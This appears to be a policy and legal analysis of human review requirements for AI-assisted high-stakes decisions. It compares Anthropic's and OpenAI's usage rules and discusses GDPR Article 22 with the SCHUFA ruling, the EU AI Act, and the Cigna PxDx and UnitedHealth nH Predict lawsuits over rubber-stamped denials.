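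| Reviewer | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A human, with no stated qualifications; a licensed professional for tailored advice that requires a licence |
| Timing | Before the advice or decision takes effect | Not stated |
| Telling the affected person that AI was involved | Required | Not part of the rule on high-stakes actions |
| Exceptions | Written into the policy, including four favourable decisions | Case by case, for partners that OpenAI approves |

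Anthropic's definitions make it easier than OpenAI's policy does for an engineer to tell whether a feature needs a reviewer. The retailer's chatbot can grant a £30 refund without a reviewer because refunds are not in any of the eleven areas. Under OpenAI's policy, the retailer has to judge whether a refund is a financial transaction that materially affects the customer. A £30 refund rarely would, but a £3,000 refund for a cancelled holiday might.

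OpenAI's rule is also short enough to be read in different ways. The legal publisher FindLaw took the 2025 version to mean that a licensed attorney or another legal expert should check legal matters, although the rule required only "human review". Because OpenAI does not specify when the review must happen, a customer might claim that checking a sample each week is enough. That would defeat the purpose of reviewing an eviction, since the tenant could be out before anyone looked at the case.

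The two companies differ most over government work. Anthropic's general policy bans AI recommendations about whom to arrest, whereas OpenAI may approve law enforcement uses that preserve human judgment. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI wants that judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It warns that reviewers may defer to the system, lack the capacity to assess its outputs or be unable to understand it. A commercial customer could usefully check its own reviewers for the same problems.

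### Why reserve these decisions at all?

Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) gave two reasons for its high-risk requirements: some decisions have significant consequences for individuals, and they require specialised expertise. Severe consequences alone do not show that a person must review a decision before it takes effect. Prior review is most valuable when the harm is also hard to undo. If a landlord's system wrongly rejects a tenant, a manager can reverse the decision the next morning if the flat is still empty, but can offer little more than an apology once another family has moved in. OpenAI similarly considers human judgment especially critical for the use of force, deprivation of liberty and other actions with "high and immediate consequences".

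It also matters whether the affected person can spot the mistake. A customer can complain about a missing refund, but a patient told by an AI system that a lump is harmless has no way to check, and may learn of the error only after the disease has spread. Disclosing that AI was involved helps a little, because the patient can then ask for a second opinion.

The law already requires a licence for some work. Illinois, for example, prohibits AI therapy services unless a licensed professional delivers them, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The law firm considers such laws closely aligned with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. A licence is evidence of training, and a regulator can revoke it.

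Nobody can discipline a language model or make it pay compensation, so Anthropic wants a qualified person to "remain accountable for what is delivered or decided". Holding that person accountable is fair only if they have a real chance to find the model's errors.

Finally, a single model may repeat the same mistake in every case with the same facts, whereas ten claims officers will make different mistakes. Suppose a model misreads one billing code and recommends denying treatment to all 300 patients whose forms contain it. A physician who notices the error on the fourth form can spare 297 patients a wrongful denial, if she can report the fault and someone fixes it.

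### When review is worth its cost

These reasons would justify reviewing almost everything if review were free. The following inequality shows when it is worth the cost. It is an illustration, and neither developer uses it in its policy. Review pays when:

> error rate × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong overrides

The left side is the average loss that review prevents per decision. On the right, a wrong override means that the reviewer changes a correct output to an incorrect one. All the figures below are assumptions. In both examples, the reviewer catches half the errors and wrongly overrides 1 correct output in 200.

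In the first example, an employee spends three minutes checking a £30 refund decision, at £20 an hour. In the second, a health insurer's AI system recommends denying a treatment, and a physician spends 20 minutes on the case, at £150 an hour. A wrongful denial costs the patient £20,000 in worse health and lost earnings. If the physician overturns a correct denial, the insurer pays £5,000 for a treatment it did not owe.

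| | Small refund | Denied treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from an error | £30 | £20,000 |
| **Loss prevented per decision** | **£0.30** | **£500** |
| Cost of review | £1.00 | £50 |
| Cost of delay | £0.10 | £20 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | £0.15 | £24 |
| **Total cost per decision** | **£1.25** | **£94** |

Reviewing the small refund costs about four times as much as it saves. If the other assumptions stay the same, review starts to save more than it costs at about £216, close to the £200 threshold in the retailer's risk appetite statement. The retailer also has a person decide every refusal, however small the refund. For a £30 refund, that is worth the expense only if a wrongful refusal costs about £125 or more, perhaps because the customer never shops there again.

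Reviewing the denied treatment saves more than five times what it costs. Review would still save more than it costs if the physician caught only 10% of the errors, but not if she caught 5%. A physician who signs denials without reading them catches none, so this calculation depends more on reviewers' measured performance than on their hourly rate.

The result also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If it counted only its own, a wrongful denial would save it £5,000 in treatment costs, so it would have little reason to pay a physician to find the error. A supplier's terms or a legal duty to review can make the insurer count the patient's loss too.

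The inequality omits some reasons for review. It puts a price on illness, which people may reasonably reject, and it excludes the value of having someone who can be held accountable for the decision. It also counts each error separately, so it undervalues a physician's discovery of the misread billing code, which spares hundreds of other patients the same error.

### Good news can go out sooner

Anthropic does not require prior review for four kinds of decision if they are wholly favourable to the individual and the law allows it:

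- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval) for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service.

The health insurer's figures show why the direction of a decision matters. Suppose the system now recommends approving treatment, and 5% of its approvals are wrong. Each wrongful approval costs the insurer £5,000, so a physician who catches half of them saves an average of £125 per decision. But she also wrongly overrides 1 in 200 correct approvals, at a cost of £20,000 to each patient. This adds an average of £95 to the £70 cost of her time and the delay, for a total of £165. Review therefore costs £40 more than it saves, though it would save slightly more than it costs if she caught 70% of the errors. Under Anthropic's exemption, the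 insurer may still choose to review approvals. It could also check a sample afterwards, without delaying anyone's treatment.

The exemption covers only wholly favourable decisions. A clinician has already ordered the care in these cases, which reduces the risk that approving it will harm a patient who doesn't need it. A partial approval is not wholly favourable, so a person must review it. For example, an insurer that pays £600 of a £1,000 claim has refused the other £400.

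Loan approvals also need review. If the invented lender used Claude to approve loans, an officer would have to review every one, and the lender would lose the time that automatic approval saves. Anthropic does not explain why it treats loan approvals differently from insurance payments. One possible reason is that a borrower may be worse off with a loan they cannot repay, while an insurance payment creates no debt. Similarly, hiring someone benefits that person but may mean rejecting everyone else who applied.

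By the same reasoning, the exemption for public benefits is harder to defend, because a favourable decision can later harm the recipient if the agency paid too much by mistake and demands the money back. An agency that relies on the exemption should therefore check a sample of its awards soon after making them, before any debts grow large.

OpenAI has no general exemption for favourable decisions. An insurer using OpenAI's models to pay large claims would need a human reviewer or an exception approved by OpenAI. But for government uses, OpenAI singles out the denial of access to essential services, which suggests that it also considers a wrongful refusal more dangerous than a wrongful approval.

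### Is a list of areas too crude?

Rules based on a list of areas can require review of trivial decisions and miss serious ones. Anthropic counts changing a worker's shifts as high-risk, even if the worker asked to swap a Tuesday for a Wednesday and the manager would have agreed. But a marketplace's decision to close an online seller's account does not clearly fall into any of the eleven areas, even if the account is the seller's only source of income.

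The exclusions deal with part of this problem because they separate general information from advice to a particular person within the same area. OpenAI's test of material effect deals with more of it, since it could exempt the shift swap and cover the seller. But each customer has to decide what is material, and one that wants to avoid paying for reviewers has a reason to decide that very little is. A list leaves less room for interpretation. It is probably best to use the supplier's list as a minimum and have the customer add any other decisions it rates as material. A marketplace could then require a person to approve every account closure even though its supplier does not.

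### Can the developers enforce their rules?

Marks & Clerk ask how Anthropic's safety teams can enforce the policy in practice. Human review is the hardest part to enforce, because most of it happens outside the developer's systems. A developer might see a model recommend that a lender refuse an application, but would not normally see whether a loan officer then read the file or just clicked "confirm".

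OpenAI used to check more before customers launched their products. According to its changelog, customers needed its approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations. It accepts that its visibility may "appropriately be limited", even for sensitive government work.

The developers have some power over customers who break the rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. But that total is not limited to breaches of the rules on high-risk uses, so it does not show that Anthropic can detect when a required human reviewer is missing.

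The rules can still work even if few violations are detected. A compliance officer who reads the policy can insist on a reviewer before a product launches, and a business customer can ask for proof that one exists. A company that ignores the policy also risks losing access to its model at short notice if the press reports a wrongful denial. None of this will stop a company willing to lie about its reviewers, so anyone who needs to know whether a lender's officers read the files can ask for its records of overturned recommendations.

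## Credit decisions: the SCHUFA ruling and the lender's duty to review

Lenders in the European Union (EU) have the same duty to involve a person no matter whose AI they use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people. A 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, showed that a lender's formal sign-off may not be enough to avoid this restriction.

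### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 applies to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

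The article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Under its three exceptions, a company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

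A lender can therefore comply in two ways. With prior review, an officer genuinely decides each application, so Article 22 does not apply. With later review, a model decides under one of the article's exceptions, and an officer reconsiders the decision if the applicant asks.

Suppose the invented Singapore lender opened a German branch that worked the same way. Its model approves 3,000 applications a month by itself. A loan contract has legal effects, so these approvals would need an exception even though the applicants are pleased with them. The lender could argue that it needs automation to make so many contracts, but its officers already decide another 2,000 applications, which weakens the argument. Explicit consent might be safer, provided an officer decides the application of anyone who refuses consent.

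The 2,000 applications that the model recommends refusing look less of a problem, because an officer handles each one.

### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

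The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is in itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. For the score's significant effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score is insufficient.

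The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation required for Article 22 decisions. The bank generally could not give her one either, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on credit scoring provided one, which that court seriously doubted. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the ruling was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22.

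### When an officer signs every refusal

Under the judgment, the credit agency must comply with Article 22, not just the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency's legal position therefore depends partly on how a bank's officers, whom it does not employ, use its score. The agency may only be supplying information if they treat the score as one fact among several, but it is making decisions if they refuse everyone below 600 points, even if an officer signs every letter.

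The CJEU's case involved three parties. Its concern about a gap in legal protection applies less to a lender that runs a model itself, because the applicant can ask the lender directly how the model works. For such a lender, the main issue is whether the officer really takes part in the decision.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. Someone who routinely applies automated results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who sees only a score fails that test, even if they are free to reject the result.

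How often the officers agree with the model is weak evidence of whether they catch its errors. At the 5% error rate assumed earlier for the lender's model, officers who corrected every wrong refusal would still confirm 95% of its recommendations, while officers who overturned only 20 a month would confirm 99%. A court could describe both as following the model in almost all cases, so the lender would need to use its monthly reassessments to show that its officers catch the errors.

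### What the applicant may learn

An officer who doesn't know why a model recommended refusal can't check or explain its reasoning. The CJEU considered this problem from the applicant's side in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

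The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A lender might write, "We would have approved this loan if your monthly income had been €2,600 instead of €2,300." The applicant could then notice that the lender had left out her second job.

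The ruling also limits the trade-secret argument that SCHUFA used against OQ. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

### What the AI Act will add

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 governs how the supplier designs such a system, and Article 26 governs how the lender uses it.

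Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the lender must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

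A supplier whose software gives loan officers no way to reverse a recommendation has a problem under Article 14 of the AI Act. If the software allows reversals but the lender disciplines officers who make them, the lender has a problem under Article 26. Neither article requires a person to approve every loan, so a lender that meets both still has to check whether it complies with Article 22 of the GDPR.

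These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved changes to the law on 16 June, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted them on 29 June. The duties for creditworthiness systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 22 already applies, so the delay does not allow lenders to rubber-stamp refusals in the meantime.

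### Two directions for Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would remove the main weakness in the German branch's argument for automatic approvals.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appears less keen. Its first compromise draft dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed the omission. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The summary of that position in the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) mentions no change to automated decisions. Negotiations can begin once the Parliament adopts its own position,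 and the present Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Emma Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules are not retroactive and mostly permit automated decisions with safeguards, whereas Article 22 prohibited them with exceptions.

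| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| May a model refuse a loan by itself? | Only under one of three exceptions | Generally yes, with safeguards |
| Is there a stricter rule for sensitive data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the applicant have a person look again? | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions; other laws that authorise automation must also provide safeguards | Yes |
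| When is a decision solely automated? | The article does not define this | When there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it |

A UK lender must also tell applicants about these decisions and let them make representations and contest the outcome. This relies heavily on applicants coming forward. If the model wrongly refuses 100 people and only ten of them ask for human review, the lender will correct at most 10 of those refusals. If the other 90 exceed the lender's risk appetite, it still needs prior human review, even though UK law no longer generally requires it.

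The Act does not fully define "meaningful". Anyone judging whether a person's involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, so heavy reliance on a credit score counts against the lender. The intelligence services have a separate rule that is easier to satisfy, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A loan officer who could overturn the score but never looks at the file might pass that test, but would struggle to pass the one for lenders.

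Ministers can specify in regulations which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. In *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the law firm Kennedys advises companies to document their human review procedures and watch for regulations from ministers.

### When the people are the problem

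Giving loan officers complete freedom to depart from the score would be a dangerous response to the SCHUFA judgment, as the case of the US student lender Earnest Operations shows. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest over its lending practices. Earnest denied the allegations, and they were not tested at trial.

The settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to its models' recommendations. In practice, until 2018, underwriters (the employees who assessed applications) could override the models on both approvals and interest rates. They had no written rules for these exceptions and did not routinely record them. Their five-page list of factors to consider did not explain how to balance them.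 An underwriter could offer someone who worked at a top law firm a better rate than the score justified, and some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes.

These overrides would have looked like independent judgment under a test that only counted disagreements with the model. But they could also introduce bias, and without records nobody could easily tell a good reason from a prejudice.

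The Attorney General's Office also alleged that human choices had shaped the models. Employees chose the variables and weights for an early refinancing model. Until September 2017, one variable was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest then allegedly designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the new model could have looked accurate when compared with past decisions because it repeated their faults.

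Another allegation was that, until June 2023, Earnest used a fixed rule to automatically reject applicants who were not US citizens and did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence. Anthropic's exemption for fixed rules would cover refusals like these, so a lender that relies on the exemption has to check the rule itself.

Earnest's employees also allegedly gave some applicants the wrong reasons for refusal. Their drop-down menu lacked some factors the models used, so they picked another reason from the list. When software generated no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the application but could not see how it had reached that result.

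The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes every year, stop using the college default rate and drop the green card rule. If its staff still use discretion, Earnest must train them, control their overrides and check their decisions annually. The settlement does not require a person to review every application.

### The evidence a lender would keep

Earnest must keep records of its decisions for at least four years. For each application, its data must include the information the model used, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, the outcome and price, and whether the borrower later fell behind. That is a useful starting point for a lender anywhere, although most of it concerns the model. To show that an officer's involvement was meaningful, the German branch could also keep:

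- the documents the officer opened, and when
- the officer's own reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the recommendation
- each officer's rate of overturned recommendations, including how many a manager reversed
- the results of reassessments by officers who had not seen the recommendation
- comparisons of overrides between groups of applicants with similar finances.

Each record has weaknesses. An officer can copy and paste reasons, or leave a document open without reading it. The records are harder to fake when combined. If an officer confirmed 90 refusals in an hour, they had an average of 40 seconds for each, and 90 nearly identical explanations would not help the lender's case. If the same officer also missed most of the errors that colleagues found in the blind reassessments, the lender should stop counting those reviews as a control.

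The records are personal data, and the GDPR allows a company to keep identifiable data only for as long as the purpose requires. The German branch would therefore have to justify its own retention period, perhaps based on how long an applicant has to bring a claim, rather than simply copy Earnest's four years. It would have to delete or anonymise the files afterwards.

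## Health decisions: insurers' denials and the requirement for a physician

Many US states require a doctor working for a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer can refuse to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

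### How Cigna's PxDx denied claims

For its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system, Cigna listed tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. When a doctor billed for a listed test or procedure, software compared its code with the code for the diagnosis. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they did not, the software sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, who signed the denial. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

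In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after the test.

According to internal records that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

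Cigna Healthcare (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm, and that it applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the check took place after treatment, so it denied nobody care, and the resulting denials made up less than 1% of all claims. In a longer reply, Cigna added that it automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through PxDx and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. It also said that medical directors did review the claims whose codes did not match, but not how long they spent on these reviews.

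*ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, in the trade publication RACmonitor, defended the practice on the grounds that many insurers, and Medicare (the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over), have rules about which diagnoses justify which tests. It also objected that ProPublica had not established which diagnosis codes van Terheyden's doctor submitted. That is a fair criticism of the example, since the software may have applied Cigna's rule correctly to a badly coded claim. But a doctor who opened the file might have noticed such a mistake, which is a good reason to have doctors open the files.

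### Why a signature was not a review

Cigna received the bill after van Terheyden's treatment was over, but a medical director could still have properly reviewed the denial before it took effect. The medical directors had the competence, but according to the former employees they did not see the patient's records, and they could not have read them in 1.2 seconds anyway. Cigna would have denied the same claims if the software had sent the letters without the doctors.

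A federal court has considered whether such a signature counts as a doctor's decision. Members of Cigna plans sued the company in California, alleging that its policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the policy's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

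Under California law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The court also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of this law, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The court has not found that Cigna did what the plaintiffs allege. At this stage it had to accept their allegations as true and decide whether they would amount to a breach. It also ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PxDx, because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills.

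On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut.

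Patients can appeal, but few do. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and no doctor would read the other 285,000 files. According to PBS, federal data for 2021 recorded more than 49 million denials by insurers, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them.

### What nH Predict estimates

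UnitedHealth Group owns the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealthcare. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool for patients who have left hospital but still need care, for instance in a nursing home. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers.

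Such an estimate can help with planning. A family that expects a three-week stay can start arranging help at home. But if similar patients need 19 days on average, some will need 12 and others 40. The estimate becomes dangerous if the insurer treats it as the date to stop paying.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, accusing it of doing that. The patients all had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The newsletter reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

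UnitedHealth says medical directors, not AI, make its coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). It says its clinical support staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan the next step. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits some background facts, including that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial, but it denies any liability.

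### The alleged 90% error rate

The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. That figure is the share of appealed denials that the patients won. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and no one would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all denials could be far below 90%.

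The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth approves any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that no patient exhausts the appeals process and becomes free to sue, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). If so, this further weakens the figure, because some reversals reflect legal tactics and are little evidence that the original denial was wrong.

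Better evidence comes from the inspector general of the US health department, whose office examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Its report covers 19 Medicare Advantage companies with 29.3 million members. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, the companies denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the reversal rate at 97% for requests that naviHealth processed.

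By those figures, the companies reversed at least 17 of every 100 denials they issued (95% of 18). They could not or would not defend at least that many, which is high enough to worry about. Some of the reversed denials may not have been errors, since an appeal may include medical records that the first reviewer never received. The report also concerns admissions, whereas the lawsuit is about insurers ending stays that had already begun, and the report does not isolate the effect of nH Predict.

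### Pressure on staff, and where the case stands

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target to keep stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, an employee could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays by a week in total. Staff under such a target might lack the authority to disagree with the tool, even if they had plenty of time and information.

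No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth treated its staff this way or whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrides them. It let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide coverage.

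The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the employees who recommend care. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, but it can withhold the source code. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but the company could have changed other policies too.

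In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to represent a class, and set an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

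### California's SB 1120 and the laws that followed

California already allowed only licensed professionals to make these denials when the PxDx story was published. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, adds rules for the AI, algorithms and other software tools that insurers use to judge medical necessity, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is too simple to be AI.

Under SB 1120, a tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or a licensed health care professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may make that decision. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which a medical director cannot do without opening the file.

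The tool must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not base its determination solely on group data, such as the lengths of other patients' stays. The state's Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law for health plans, and its Department of Insurance does so for health insurance policies. Both can inspect the tools.

Several states have since passed similar laws, with differences in wording that could matter in court:

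| State law | Main restriction on medical-necessity denials |
|---|---|
| Maryland, HB 820 (2025) | The tool may not rely solely on group data or replace the role of a health care provider |
| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make the denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (in force from January 2026) | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for the denial |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force from July 2026) | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment |

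Nebraska's wording leaves the most room for rubber-stamping, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature is a second basis for the denial. Arizona's requirement of individual review rules out signing denials in batches. The Texas rule sounds the strictest, but it is hard to tell when a doctor who reads the software's recommendation before denying a claim is letting the software "partly" decide.

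State laws also leave out many patients. As the Minnesota ruling shows, federal law overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Federal law on employee benefits also limits what states can require of health plans that employers fund themselves. Patients in either kind of plan may have to rely on federal rules or, like the plaintiffs in both lawsuits, on their insurer's written promises.

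### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In 2023 it required fewer than 400,000 such approvals, while Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, is now testing wider use of prior approval in a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

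Technology companies use AI to help assess requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A provider can treat the patient without asking in advance, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Software may help approve a request, but CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to make any decision to deny one.

CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary care. It adjusts the payments for quality, but a company can still earn more by refusing more care, and the company chooses and pays the clinicians who review its refusals. Requiring those clinicians to be licensed does not remove this conflict of interest. CMS could check whether it affects decisions by having clinicians with no stake in the savings reassess a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged.

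### How many physicians does a real review need?

An insurer that promises physician review needs enough physicians to do it. The invented health insurer in the earlier cost example allowed 20 minutes for each denial. Suppose it receives 4,000 requests every working day.

| | |
|---|---|
| Requests a day | 4,000 |
| Share that the software recommends denying | 10% |
| Cases for a physician | 400 |
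| Time for a real review | 20 minutes |
| Reviewing time needed a day | 133 hours |
| Time one physician can spend reviewing a day | 6 hours |
| **Physicians needed** | **23** |

If each physician works 220 of the year's 250 working days, the insurer has to employ 26 to cover leave and sickness. It has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adjusts the software. For example, if the share of recommended denials rises to 15%, the insurer needs 34 physicians at work each day instead of 23.

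Now suppose the insurer employs only five physicians, and its risk appetite statement reads, "A physician reviews every denial. We answer every request within one working day." The statement contains no figure for review time, so the directors never learn that its two promises conflict. Five physicians who spend 20 minutes on each case can finish 90 a day, and by the end of the first week 1,550 patients are waiting.

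Managers can see the backlog but not how carefully anyone reads, so they ask the physicians to speed up. To clear 400 cases a day, each physician has to average four and a half minutes per file, or less than three if two colleagues are ill. The obvious way to save time is to skim the file and trust the recommendation. Nobody has told the physicians to rubber-stamp denials, and the insurer can still truthfully report that a physician signed each one.

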